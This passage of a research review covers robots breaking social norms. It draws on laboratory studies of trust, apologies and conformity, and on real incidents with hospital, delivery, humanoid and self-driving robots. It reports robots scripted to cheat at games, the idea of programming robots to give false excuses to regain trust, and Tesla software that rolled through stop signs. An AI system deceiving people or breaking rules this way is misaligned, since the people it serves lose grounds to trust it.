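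The distinction between technical failures and norm violations matters because much of the evidence about misbehaving robots concerns failures. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that almost all the errors researchers had studied were technical and that only a few studies had looked at norm violations. If residents distrust a robot that brings the wrong pills, its makers have a reason to make it reliable, but they still don't know whether it needs to knock before entering a room.

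Experimenters cannot always control what kind of error participants think a robot has made. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) points out that participants may find an action entirely appropriate even though engineers would count it as an error. If a robot talks over someone, one person may find it rude while another may think it has trouble hearing.

### What the studies cover

Steven Lawrence and colleagues surveyed experiments on robots and social norms in *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). An earlier version appears in Lawrence's master's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023). The team narrowed 3,227 search results to 69 articles, published between 2006 and February 2023, that tested robots on people. Some articles covered several kinds of norm, so the survey has 78 entries. Fifty concern how a robot moves around people, how it talks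 and gestures, or how close it comes. Six concern everyday conduct such as littering and jumping a queue, and two concern cheating. The team left out articles mainly about morality.

People usually rated robots that followed norms as safer, more polite, more predictable or more trustworthy. For example, they preferred robots that kept to the right when passing someone, or that asked permission when somebody blocked the way. But in one study, a robot that waited for a lift in a fixed spot outside the queue seemed less intrusive than one that queued. In another, people adjusted their own behaviour more when a human came too close than when a robot did.

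Many of the movement studies compare navigation software that takes people into account with software that does not. A robot running the second kind may seem unsafe or clumsy as well as rude, so the broken norm may explain only part of its low ratings. Lawrence also calls for more research across cultures, in realistic settings, over repeated encounters and with measures other than questionnaires. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* likewise criticizes earlier experiments for testing norm-following only in specific scenarios.

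### Robots that cheat

Cheating is a clearer violation than bad navigation. In 2010 Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale University had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly with some people, but with others it sometimes declared itself the winner after losing, or changed its hand gesture after seeing the player's. Players rated the cheating robot as less fair and honest, but they also engaged with it more and were more likely to credit it with thoughts and intentions. They tended to see the false announcements as a malfunction and the changed gestures as cheating, although both gave the robot an unearned win.

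The robot that changed its gesture also moved more, and the extra movement might have caught people's attention. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 83 people. Their robot changed its gesture in every group, to win in one group and to lose or tie in the others. Players were most likely to notice the change, and to protest, when the robot cheated to win, so extra movement cannot explain the reaction.

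In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (2020), Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people each play 30 rounds against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or just stretched its hand. Players reacted emotionally to all three violations, but they spoke more to the robot only after it cheated.

Lawrence describes an experiment by Kerstin Haring and colleagues in which players reacted more strongly to a cheating robot than to a cheating person. They also rated the robot as less warm and less competent than the person, though they might have done so even if neither had cheated. Breaking a norm may not make a robot seem to have more of a mind. In two experiments with videos, people attributed at least as much of a mind to a robot that followed norms as to one that broke them.

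Findings from games may not hold in other settings, because players expect some trickery. Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) found in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* that players were more willing to accept lying by their robot referee than by robots in general.

### A badly behaved opponent

Lawrence's team tried a wider range of violations. They recruited 62 people, whose average age was 24, and analysed data from 60. Each participant took turns with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to look for household objects hidden in a laboratory. Participants believed that they would earn two dollars for every object they found, and that the robot was acting on its own, although hidden operators controlled parts of its behaviour. With half of the participants, the robot broke a norm on each of its last four turns:

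- It rammed two boxes marked "fragile", which carried a note asking people not to move them.
- It went on searching after its time had run out, using up part of the participant's turn.
- It made a loud noise on finding an object, although the experimenters had asked for quiet because of other research nearby.
- It took a cup from the participant's tray and counted it as its own.

With the other half, the robot gave up when it could not reach an object or ran out of time. Everyone then filled in questionnaires about the robot and the game.

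| Measure (possible scores) | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke the norms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot in future (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |

Discomfort was higher by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Trust, which Lawrence measured by willingness to rely on the robot, and enjoyment were each lower by about half a standard deviation. But the team compared the groups on six scales, and with six independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Only the result for discomfort would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

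The robot's misconduct also changed who won. Participants usually beat the well-behaved robot, which could find at most three of its five objects, but the misbehaving robot often won by one object. People may enjoy a game less when they lose, and may like an opponent less for beating them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the broken norms from the effect of losing.

Sensors on participants' hands recorded their pulse and sweating, but faulty equipment and other problems left usable data from only 25 people. Those who faced the misbehaving robot had more bursts of sweating during its violations than while reading quietly beforehand. The other group showed no such increase during the same turns. The sweating may partly reflect surprise, since a sudden noise or a robot crashing into boxes would startle people even if no norm forbade it. Heart rate variability, which tends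 to fall under stress, showed no significant change during the violations. On video, participants who met the misbehaving robot showed more anger, but also more surprise and amusement.

### Liking, trust and reliance

People sometimes like a robot better when it makes mistakes. In 2017 Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had 45 people answer a small humanoid robot's questions and build with Lego bricks on its instructions. The robot made errors with about half of the participants. Some of these errors broke norms and others were technical failures. Participants liked the faulty robot significantly better than the one that made no errors, and did not think it less intelligent. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report that describes this study, adds that people often smile when a robot gets something wrong.

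This need not conflict with Lawrence's results, because one team measured how much people liked a robot and Lawrence's measured how much they trusted it. People can enjoy a robot's company without expecting it to act well when something is at stake. A resident, for example, might be fond of a clumsy robot and still check the pills it brings. Little was at stake when a robot made mistakes in a Lego session, but Lawrence's participants thought they were losing money.

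People's willingness to rely on a robot can also differ from what they do. Lawrence's review describes an experiment in which a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throwing letters in the bin and watering a house plant with orange juice. Whether they complied did not depend on how reliable and trustworthy they thought the robot was. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency with smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot that offered to guide them out, although half had just seen it perform badly as a guide.

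People may go along with an unreliable robot because they are in a hurry, have no other help, or assume that the experimenters know what they are doing. Some of these reasons also apply in a care home. A resident who distrusts the robot may still take her pills from it if nobody else brings them. A manager who saw only that she took them could wrongly conclude that the unannounced visits had done no harm.

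### Expressive robots that make mistakes

Designers often give robots gestures and facial cues to engage people. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested whether such expressiveness makes a robot's errors more damaging. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and gave the others the same advice while staying motionless (Drexel University, *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*).

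In each of three rounds, the robot chatted with the participant, argued about which object would be most useful on a desert island, and commented on his ranking of five paintings. It behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third it interrupted, asked him to repeat himself, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. They also surveyed him about his trust in the robot, measured blood oxygen at the front of his brain, and tested his saliva for oxytocin, a hormone scientists usually associate with bonding.

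People's reported trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and its influence over their decisions fell by more than half. When the expressive robot made errors, people also showed more activity in brain regions used to reason about other minds. Oxytocin rose during the errors, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less. The researchers conclude that oxytocin may act as a warning signal in this setting, and that people saw the expressive robot's errors as a social breach and the motionless robot's as glitches.

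Accounts of the study differ on how much expressiveness adds to the damage. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. The researchers' own article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It says that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that the difference expressiveness made was in how people's brains handled the errors. Their scientific paper warns that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging, but its proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behaviour is based on exploratory analyses of small groups of men.

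In the main experiment, the errors also came last for everyone, when participants had been talking to a robot for a long time and may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues checked the pattern with the order varied and found only weak support for it, though in the same direction. The brain activity is also hard to interpret, since an illogical partner may require more thought.

The bigger problem for the argument about norms is that the robot broke norms and failed at its task in the same round. It interrupted people, which is rude, but it also gave illogical advice, which people have good reason to follow less often. The study shows that people stop listening to a robot that is both rude and wrong, but not how much influence a polite robot would lose if it started interrupting.

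### Apologies and explanations

Breaking a norm would matter less if a robot could easily win back trust, and people do seem to regain part of their trust after a robot apologises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. After the apology, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost when the task was delivering bricks, and 38% when it was gathering information. If trust had dropped from 80 to 60, a 44% recovery would bring it back to about 69. People's views of how the robot communicated recovered most, while their views of its competence recovered only in part.

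That robot failed at its task, while Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied something closer to a broken norm, a teammate that refuses to help. They had 38 people play a firefighting computer game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot declined. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both cases, it came back to help 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout.

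| Robot's reply | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It must help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly softened the initial drop in trust, but by the end, players who heard it had regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others. On a longer questionnaire, the two groups' scores fell by almost the same amount, 6.4 points among players who heard that the robot was busy and 5.8 points among those who got the explanation. The first drop was just statistically significant and the second was not.

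The explanation may also have worked because it was a good excuse. Once players knew that somebody was in danger, they could see the robot had not let the team down. A robot that walked in on a resident because its software ignored doors would have no such excuse. Players who heard only that the robot was busy still regained half their trust, perhaps because it went back to helping them. A robot that failed to knock could do the equivalent by knocking from then on.

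An apology helps a robot less if the robot then repeats the offence. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that let people down three times. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after the third violation. Denials worked worst. Webb and colleagues point out that people may not have had time to regain trust before the robot let them down again. The violations were mistakes at a task, so the results show that words do not cancel out repeated incompetence, but they are weaker evidence about repeated rudeness.

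How well a robot can repair trust also depends on whether people think it broke the norm deliberately. In 2019 Sarah Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise. The robot presented this either as a mistake or as deliberate, and then either apologised or denied responsibility. Players were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented the act as deliberate and then denied responsibility. Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that ignored directions regained the most trust by blaming outside circumstances, and the least by admitting a lapse of integrity. Designers could exploit this by programming robots to make false excuses, but that would break the norm of honesty.

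### A robot that seems willing to do wrong

A robot might also weaken people's commitment to a norm. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, noticed that robots could do this by asking a question that seems innocent. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people called Sean. If it asks which one, it implies that it would be willing to punch at least one of them. Even if the robot later refuses, it has already treated the request as acceptable.

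A robot can have a working moral check and still ask for clarification of an impermissible command. Jackson and Williams (2019) explain in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* that language-capable robots typically ask for clarification as soon as their software finds an ambiguity, before it works out what the speaker intends or whether the act is permissible.

An online experiment tested the effect by showing participants a short video in which a person and a Pepper robot discuss an experiment running on a laboratory computer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot would think it permissible to knock over one of the computers, and whether they thought so themselves. They then watched a second video. In one version, the person asks the robot to inspect "the computer" and the robot asks which of the two to inspect. In the other, the person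 asks it to knock over the computer and the robot asks which one to knock over. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

The exchange about knocking over a computer misled people about what the robot considered permissible and made them more accepting of the act themselves. A preliminary experiment by the same group, in which participants only read such dialogues, had found the same. Its data were about a thousand times as likely if the dialogue weakened the norm as if it made no difference. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, and even a small effect can produce a ratio this large.

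However, the videos differ in what the person says as well as in what the robot asks. A viewer might think that someone who works in the laboratory has the right to have its computers knocked over. Similarly, in the study by Kelly and colleagues, people found harmful acts more acceptable once an authority allowed them. The person's order could therefore explain some of the change.

Jackson and Williams later built software that checks whether each possible meaning of a request is permissible before the robot replies. They tested it on people and reported that it reduced both problems, which suggests that the robot's reply matters. This is useful confirmation, but it comes from the same researchers and concerns people's opinions about a request they have just witnessed. No one has yet shown that hearing a robot ask such a question makes people more willing to damage a computer.

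### Conforming to robots

For robots to change norms by example, people must be willing to copy what the robots do. Several researchers have tested this by replacing the confederates in Solomon Asch's experiment with robots. Early attempts found no conformity. Nicole Salomons and colleagues suspected that people had not trusted the robots' eyesight, so in 2018 they tried a game with no objectively right answer. Each of 30 people played with three small robots, giving a first answer and then a final one. Those who saw the robots' answers in between switched to match them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not see them and could match them only by chance.

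Many of the players stopped conforming after the robots gave a plainly wrong answer. This suggests that they had been using the robots as a source of information rather than simply giving in to group pressure. But a later experiment in Lawrence's review found that people's conformity to a group of robots varied with both the information they had and the pressure they were under.

In the same year, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues used Asch's line-judging task, in which the right answer is obvious, to test 60 adults and 43 children aged seven to nine. The adults conformed to other people but not to three small humanoid robots. The children did conform to the robots. They answered correctly 87% of the time when alone and 75% when the robots were present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched what the robots had said.

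The children in Vollmer's experiment may have thought the robots knew better, or may not have wanted to contradict them. In either case, a robot can sway children against what they can see for themselves, so designers have more reason to worry about a robot setting a bad example in a classroom than in an office. The experiment does not show whether frail or confused adults would respond more like the children or like the other adults.

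Like Asch's original experiment, these experiments do not show people giving up a norm. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiments by Gächter and colleagues with a robot as the violator and count how many people then break the rule themselves.

A robot's presence alone does not seem to protect norms. In one experiment in Lawrence's review, people who saw somebody else cheat became more likely to cheat themselves, even with a robot in the room. An active robot may do more good. In 2020 Margaret Traeger and colleagues had 153 people play a game in groups of three, each group with a robot. When the robot told personal stories, joked or admitted its mistakes, the people talked more with one another. A robot can therefore improve how people treat each other during a game, but the researchers did not ask whether people came to expect such openness of one another.

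### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments ended within an hour or two. Jackson and Williams asked for opinions immediately after a ten-second video, and the firefighters in Webb's game regained much of their trust within the game's 20 minutes or so. Many of Salomons's players stopped following the robots before the game ended. These results suggest that some effects fade quickly, but the participants met an unfamiliar robot once and knew they would not have to live with it.

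Residents who meet a robot every day might get used to its lapses, or small annoyances might build up until they refuse to have it in the room. The nurses might copy the robot, or might knock more carefully because they had seen how residents reacted to it. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often staff knock, over several months, on wards where the robot knocks and on wards where it doesn't.

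## What has happened when robots broke norms in public and at work

Some hospitals have had delivery robots for two decades, so their staff have worked around the same machine for much longer than participants in laboratory studies do. On streets, people now encounter robots without having volunteered to. These encounters reveal problems that experiments miss, although it is often unclear whether the robot, its operator or its maker was at fault.

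### Hospital wards

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied how staff at one hospital worked with an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the medical units came to resist it, while those on the post-partum units, which look after mothers who have just given birth, made it part of their routine.

The robot, called TUG, found its own way along corridors and into lifts, and played a message when it arrived. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, an account of the research for general readers, describes a nurse on a cancer ward who swore at the robot and threatened to kick it in the camera when it kept announcing itself while she was on the phone. Some of her colleagues did kick it. One person said that it "doesn't have the manners we teach our children", and felt insulted that the robot drove straight on while staff stood aside for patients.

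These staff expected a colleague to wait for a good moment before interrupting, and to give way to patients. TUG drove itself and behaved the same way on every ward because it could not tell whether anyone was busy. It announced itself, as the nurse-assistant robot in Malle and colleagues' example has to, and people on busy wards objected to this. A nurse would also tell a colleague that the drugs had arrived, but she would wait until the colleague was off the phone.

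Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference between the units to their patients. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and the corridors were crowded and cluttered. According to Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?*, emergencies were rarer on the post-natal unit, staff there handled fewer tasks at once, and a maintenance worker was always present to load the linen.

Bad manners may explain only part of the resistance. The robot broke down more easily in crowded corridors, and staff on the medical units felt its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. People waiting for a stuck robot may call it rude when their real complaint is that it is useless. But breakdowns alone do not easily explain why staff said they felt "disrespected". The robot's maker, Aethon, used the findings to improve the design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison,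 2010).

St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, brought in 21 transport robots in 2006 to carry food, rubbish and equipment along fixed routes. *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (Søraa and Fostervold, 2021) describes how people there came to treat these steel boxes as social beings. The researchers had set out to study how people used the building, but interviewees kept bringing up the robots. The complaints and praise are therefore more telling than if someone had asked for opinions about robots.

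The most serious complaint was about the lifts, where the robots could initially override every other user. One nurse was taking a patient back from recovery when a robot claimed the lift, and they had to get out in the basement and wait until it had finished. Patients should go before laundry in a hospital, but the robot broke that norm because its designers had given it priority. Søraa told Norwegian SciTech News, in *An automated box on wheels* (2021), that such robots should not be able to take over a lift that sick patients need.

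The same robots were also impolite, and people enjoyed it. The hospital had given them a voice that ordered people, in the strong local dialect, to move out of the way. The father of a terminally ill child found one wedged between some trolleys, telling them to move, and described it to the researchers as a bright moment in a dark time. People forgave harmless rudeness more readily than the loss of a lift. This fits the experiments in which people liked robots that made harmless mistakes.

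### Delivery robots on pavements

Two people who meet on a pavement usually both adjust to avoid each other, but when a person meets a delivery robot, the person often does most of the adjusting. Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti analysed video recordings of such robots on public streets in 2024 and concluded that the robots got through because people made room for them, often so briefly that an observer could miss it.

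Stepping aside for a robot is a minor inconvenience, but these inconveniences add up for someone who lives on a delivery route. Josh Robertson, who lives on Chicago's North Side, told CBS News in *Hundreds of North Side residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot* that the robots amused him until he kept having to move aside for them. He started a petition asking the city to pause its trial of robots run by the companies Coco and Serve until it had published safety data and held a public hearing. Nearly 700 people had signed by the time of that report, and more than 2,500 had signed by the time The Independent published *Chicago residents are rushing to sign petition to ban delivery robots*.

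Some residents also reported injuries. Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it visible. He needed stitches. Caity Collins, who works at a restaurant, said that a robot ran into the back of her leg. Running into people from behind clearly breaks a norm. Fault is harder to assign in Jonas's case, because two pedestrians can also collide at a corner without either having done wrong.

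Both companies replied that their robots go no faster than five miles an hour and slow down near pedestrians. A Serve employee added that a robot has 1/3,000th the kinetic energy of a car. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 30 miles an hour has 36 times the energy of an equally heavy robot at five, and the car's greater weight accounts for the rest. The comparison is useful when a vehicle hits someone, but less so when someone trips over a robot, because most of the energy then comes from the person's own fall.

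The comparison also leaves out obstruction, which can be worse for people who cannot step aside. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a wide road when she found a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. The University of Pittsburgh suspended the robots' trial. The robot had stopped, which engineers usually regard as safe, but pedestrians waiting to cross know to leave the ramp free.

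Cities can set terms for these robots or exclude them. Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to keep them off its pavements after accessibility advocates objected. Chicago licensed two companies for a limited trial, which cannot continue past May 2027 unless the city council acts.

Some people in Philadelphia have mistreated the robots that Uber Eats introduced there in March 2026, which are made by Avride. *Roboții Uber Eats aduc tensiuni pe străzile din Philadelphia. Locuitorii reacționează agresiv* (Moise, 2026) relays reports that passers-by kicked one robot until it fell over and then set it upright again, and that somebody sat on another. Avride called this a familiar stage of any launch, in which curious people test how a robot reacts. Lindsay Ouellette, a doctoral student in social psychology at Temple University, compared the irritation to what people feel behind a slow walker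 or someone looking at a phone. If she is right, people expect the robot to follow an ordinary norm of the pavement. They do not give it the protection they give a person, though, since few pedestrians kick a slow walker.

The best-known protest there was about companies replacing human couriers, not about how the robots behaved. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, has spent months standing in front of Uber Eats robots. On 14 October 2026 she refused several police requests to let one pass, as Hunt (2026) reports in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*. Officers arrested her and issued a violation notice for disorderly conduct. She plans to contest the notice, arguing that it infringes her right to protest.

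The robot that Marvin blocked waited for her, as a considerate pedestrian would. This made her protest possible, and she would presumably object just as much to a robot with perfect manners. A company that counted every blocked or damaged robot as a reaction to bad behaviour would therefore misunderstand some of its opponents. The police enforced a norm against Marvin, who would not move.

### Humanoids in the street

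In early March 2026, a 70-year-old woman in Macau stopped on a narrow pavement at about nine in the evening to look at her phone. When she turned round, a humanoid robot was standing close behind her. She shouted that it was making her heart race, and police came and led the robot away. It never touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital for a check-up, as Chee (2026) reports in *Robot In Macau Gets "Arrested" For Harassing Pedestrian*. She had left the hospital by the next morning and did not pursue the matter.

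The robot, apparently a Unitree G1, is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. It belonged to a local education centre that used it for publicity. Accounts differ on how far a person was controlling it:

- Arora (2026) reports the police as saying that a man of about 50 was operating it remotely while testing it outdoors.
- The Indian Express (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports the head of the centre as saying that it was running on programmed instructions combined with remote supervision.

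According to the operator, the robot stopped because it could not get past the woman. The head of the centre suggested that its lights may have startled her when she turned. Either way, the robot avoided a collision but still broke a norm, because a person who comes up behind a stranger at night will usually hang back or say "excuse me". The operator neglected to do this if he was steering, and if the software stopped the robot, it treated the woman only as an obstacle. The police evidently thought the operator was responsible, since they returned the robot to him and told him to be more careful.

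The Cologne case is more serious. Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot about four feet tall approached a 16-year-old girl from behind on a busy nightlife street. According to the police, it touched her buttocks and repeatedly made thrusting movements towards her. CBS News, in *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, reports that the robot's 16-year-old owner and his 19-year-old companion apparently livestreamed the encounter and commented on it. Officers found the robot in a car boot and seized it and both suspects' phones.

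One of those involved claimed on TikTok that the robot had accidentally bumped into a woman while avoiding somebody else. Longer videos appear to show the sexual gestures continuing after the contact. The Free Press Journal, in *Germany: Robot Seized After Allegedly Groping 16-Year-Old Girl In Cologne*, reports that one of the young men repeatedly shouted at the robot and pulled it back while people nearby laughed. He may have been trying to stop it or performing for the camera. In mid-October investigators did not yet know whether someone had been steering the robot or had programmed the movements beforehand, and they had not charged anyone.

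If the police account is right, the girl was wronged, whatever the robot "intended". The difficulty is legal and doesn't involve machine morality. Sexual harassment under German law generally requires bodily contact between people, which legal experts told the broadcaster RTL could make the case hard to prosecute. The police are instead investigating a sexually motivated insult. Whoever drafted the harassment offence assumed that people grope others with their own bodies, but someone can also do it with a remote-controlled robot.

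Humanoid robots can also injure people during performances. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, June 2026) describes an online video from Xinjiang, China, in which a Unitree G1 in a clown wig spins and kicks a watching boy, who doubles up and falls. The boy was not seriously hurt. The article is mostly jokes, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the kick itself. It mentions engineers who said the robot was working "as intended". If that is true, the robot carried out its routine, and the organisers broke the relevant norm by letting children stand within reach of a machine that kicks.

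### Self-driving cars and informal rules

Other road users respond to a self-driving car as a participant in traffic, so it is a social robot by the definition used here. Traffic law determines who has priority in many situations, and drivers work out the rest among themselves. For example, one driver slows to open a gap, and another takes this as an invitation to move in.

In 2023 Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined videos that members of the public had uploaded of cars driven by Waymo's and Tesla's software. Some cars failed to yield to others, and some failed to go when somebody had yielded to them. A car that hesitates in a gap may break no law, but it wastes the other driver's courtesy and holds up everyone behind. The videos show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how often, because people tend to upload the drives they find interesting. Both companies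 have also changed their software since.

Drivers also share habits that the law forbids. At American stop signs, many slow to walking pace and roll on if nobody is coming, although the law requires a full stop. Tesla built this habit into a test version of its driver-assistance software, which a human driver had to supervise. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, a car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It did so only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

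NHTSA said that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from its rolling-stop feature, but it recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Rolling stops have a high prevalence, and other drivers' demand for a full stop may be fairly weak, but the regulator enforced the written rule. The episode shows that a company that copies what people do can end up programming an offence, though it doesn't settle whether a robot ought to copy such a habit.

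### Driverless cars and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and they must wait until the lights go off and the arm retracts. Texas law requires this, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) notes in its file on Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin. Most people would also call stopping a moral norm, since it protects children who may step into the road.

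The first federal inquiry began with a video of a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an evaluation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles on 17 October 2025, and *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. In December, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it would look for similar incidents.

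A week later Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would in certain circumstances set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. The software could recognise the situation and start to respond correctly, but it sometimes failed to make the car wait for as long as the norm required.

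Waymo had finished the update on 17 November 2025, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month. According to *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Agrawal, 2026), the district's lawyer wrote that one car had passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when its buses were running, and Waymo refused. By late January 2026, some news reports put the number of violations in Austin that school year at 19 or more, and others put it at two dozen.

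Waymo replied that none of these incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, CBS News reports in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The two counts cannot be compared directly, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need the number of times each met a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars do so thousands of times a week across the United States, but that figure is not specific to Austin.

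A person's wrong answer can lead a robot to break a norm it had been following. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Land Line reported these details in *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings.

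Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and only one was a Waymo. A robot that learned the norm by watching traffic on that street would have wrongly concluded that passing the stopped bus was acceptable. Every car that passed exposed the children on the bus to the same danger, but only the Waymo drew a federal investigation. This may be unfair to Waymo as a judgement of that morning, but it makes more sense as a way to prevent later incidents, since a single fault in the software or remote assistance can affect thousands of cars.

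The problem continued after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The new query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

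The update did not solve the problem, since a majority of the incidents came after it, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen. If the count covers August 2025, when the school year began, to early November 2026, about nine of those twelve school months came after the update. A steady rate would therefore put about three-quarters of the incidents after it, and a share between half and three-quarters would mean that the rate had fallen. NHTSA has not made the total public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

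### Five kinds of cost

The table sorts the cases by what they cost people. Some appear more than once.

| Cost | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bodily harm | Collisions in Chicago; the kick in Xinjiang |
| Fright | The woman in Macau |
| Obstruction | The lift in Trondheim; the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh; pavements in Chicago; hesitant self-driving cars |
| Extra work for others | TUG's interruptions; pedestrians making way |
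| Public rejection | Kicks aimed at TUG and at Philadelphia's robots; Marvin's protest; the petition in Chicago; the Austin school district's request |

Two of the most serious cases are hard to describe in terms of distress or injury alone. The girl in Cologne may have been frightened, but the main complaint is that somebody wronged her, which would be true even if she had laughed it off. The cars in Austin hit nobody, but they exposed children to a danger that the norm exists to remove. Waiting for an injury before counting this as a harm would defeat the purpose of the norm.

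Robots can also injure people without obviously breaking a norm. Outside a school in Santa Monica, California, a student got out of a queuing car and hurried across the road between vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still struck her, and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026. A careful human driver might have passed the queue more slowly, or might have hit her harder. Until investigators settle that, the collision does not count as harm from breaking a norm.

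These cases do not show how often robots break norms, because nobody publishes how many pedestrians pass a delivery robot without trouble or how many hours humanoids spend in the street. News reports also probably overstate the share of bizarre incidents and miss most of the obstruction and extra work. A video of police leading a humanoid away becomes popular, while a nurse who loses two minutes to a robot in a lift will probably tell nobody unless a researcher asks.

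These cases also can't show that a polite robot would have fared better, because none includes a matching street or ward where the same robot kept the norm. Mutlu and Forlizzi come closest by comparing two kinds of unit, but there the wards differed while the robot stayed the same. To give a usable rate of collisions and blockages on pavements, companies would have to report these incidents along with the distances their robots travelled. Robertson's petition asks Chicago to publish similar data on safety and accessibility.

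## What conformity requires of a robot, and how far current systems manage it

TUG, a hospital delivery robot, announced itself the same way on every ward, although staff on busy wards objected to the interruptions. A fixed rule works only if the situations where a robot applies it are alike in every way that matters to people.

In some jobs, a robot could conform to the relevant norms with a handful of rules. For a robot that carries linen along a single service corridor at night, these might include keeping right, stopping for people and leaving doorways clear. Its designers could test each rule separately, and its software would not need to represent norms.

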